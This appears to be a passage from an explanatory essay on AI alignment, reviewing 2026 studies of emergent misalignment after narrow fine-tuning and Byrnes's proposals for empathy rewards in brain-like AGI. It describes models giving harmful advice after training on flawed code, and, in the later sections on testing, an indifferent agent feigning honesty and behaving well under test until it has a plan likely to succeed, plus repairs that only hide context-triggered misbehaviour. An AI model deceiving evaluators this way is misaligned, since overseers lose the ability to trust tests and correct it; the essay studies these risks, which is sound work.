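More recent experiments with language models seem to show that a small change can make a system's values worse in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to coding, while the original model gave none. When a user complained about her husband, for example, the retrained model suggested hiring a hitman. The rate of harmful answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

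Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code with requests in which the user openly asked for security flaws, for example for teaching. This did not have the same broad effect. They therefore suggest that the model responds to the apparent intention behind the code as well as to the code itself. As in the simple reward example, the size of a change is a poor guide to the damage it does.

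Other systems vary widely in how they react to such training. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, the models' average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relationship to model size. The most resistant model may have scored so low because the training method altered fewer of its parts. The model with the highest score also lost some of its general ability, which may have made its values look worse than they were.

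Starting conditions also appear to matter. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow training partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

Apparent repairs can also be misleading. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Forty safe examples seemed to correct the resulting misalignment, which didn't return even when they trained the model on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, training on risky advice could misalign the model again. The result comes from a single model, but it suggests that superficial features of the examples can make values look either fragile or robust.

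These experiments do not test brain-like circuitry either. Betley's team took a model that had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing and trained it to imitate examples, without altering a reward function. An error in an innate reward would influence learning from the beginning. Some researchers think the team's training strengthened a villainous character already present in the model, though others blame the intentions that the examples imply or the training process itself. The harmful behaviour was also scattered and served no particular goal, whereas Byrnes worries about an agent that pursues its goals competently. The experiments do show that a change in one area can have effects where designers weren't looking.

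### Engineers compared with evolution

Selection has already filtered the genetic variants found in living people, so people's robustness to those variants may not extend to a programmer's typing errors. Humans also have partly redundant ways of detecting other people, so a blind man can still recognise a voice or a touch. A programmer might rely on a single detector because it did well in a test.

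Engineers can also make mistakes that no human genome has produced. They could reverse an agent's response to everyone at once, give it sympathy without any wish for approval, or build a person test that responds to video but not to text. Severe callousness affects a small minority of people, and the rest can often restrain them. A fault in a widely used AGI would be in every copy, so there would be no unaffected majority to restrain them.

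However, engineers can do things that would be impossible or monstrous with children. They could raise 100 copies of an agent with different values of w, compare the results and discard the failures. They could also restore a missing reward and retrain the agent from scratch. Byrnes assumes that training a brain-like AGI would need much less computing power than most people expect, so each attempt could be quick. But he also assumes that rival groups would build their own AGI within a year or two, possibly months, which would leave little time for careful comparisons.

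Engineers could also leave out harmful drives. Byrnes suggests making the friend-or-enemy signal always positive, which would prevent the AGI from enjoying anyone's pain. He thinks an AGI without spite could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims.

Byrnes's more serious concern is that an AGI that had never felt spite might be unable to recognise it in others, because his proposed circuit reads other people's emotions by briefly simulating them. Some people who have never felt pain can still recognise it in others, which is somewhat encouraging, though they have known other kinds of suffering. Byrnes suggests that the AGI might need a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training. Alternatively, programmers could search the trained system for its concepts of human emotions and label them directly.

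Labels of this kind could become wrong later, so a reward function that is right at the start is not guaranteed to stay right. If the programmers keep updating the labels, new technology may produce cases in which the labels no longer match what the programmers intended. If they stop, the AGI's concepts may change until the old labels no longer mean the same thing. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable, but points out that human societies face the same dilemma.

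### Whether tests would catch an indifferent agent

Asking an agent moral questions would reveal very little. Psychopaths usually know the right answers, and a capable agent with w = 0 would have even more reason to learn them, because giving the right answers would make people more likely to trust it.

Good behaviour during a test is only slightly more informative. Byrnes thinks an agent will learn to seem honest more easily than it will learn to be honest, because people react immediately to how it seems. An indifferent agent that feared getting caught might behave perfectly until it had a plan that was very likely to succeed.

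Tests can also miss a fault if they cover the wrong behaviour. In experiments by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code or flawed mathematics gave no harmful answers, on average, to the eight questions that most researchers use. But in more detailed tests, training on the code increased discrimination by 0.18 on the 0-to-1 scale, and training on the mathematics increased deception by 0.31. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which attempted repairs only hid the problem, so the models passed standard tests but still misbehaved when a particular context triggered it.

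A faulty person test would be more likely to miss a particular group, such as people who cannot speak, than to miss people at random. If all the testers' volunteers could speak, testing even thousands of them would not reveal the fault. If the test instead missed a random 5% of people, testers who tried it on 59 randomly chosen people would have about a 95% chance of including at least one whom it missed.

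Engineers can record an agent's reward directly, whereas nobody can take a comparable measurement from a callous child. If the agent watches someone suffer and its sympathy reward stays at zero, the reward is probably missing or the person test has failed. If the reward rises, its sign is probably reversed. Such a record would reveal many errors in the reward function, but not what the agent had learned from its rewards. Subject A, the woman injured at 15 months, may have had fairly normal innate reactions and still never learned to care.

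Designers could check their tests by training one copy with w = 0.30 and a deliberately indifferent copy with w = 0, then asking testers who did not know which was which to tell them apart. Berg and Lulla have already done something similar with a language model, making it callous while leaving its cognitive empathy intact. If the testers could not identify the indifferent copy, passing the same tests would be no evidence that the real system cared about others. If they could, the designers would still have to repeat the exercise with more capable agents, which would be better at pretending. Byrnes says his proposal is still far from a complete plan with tests for each of its assumptions.
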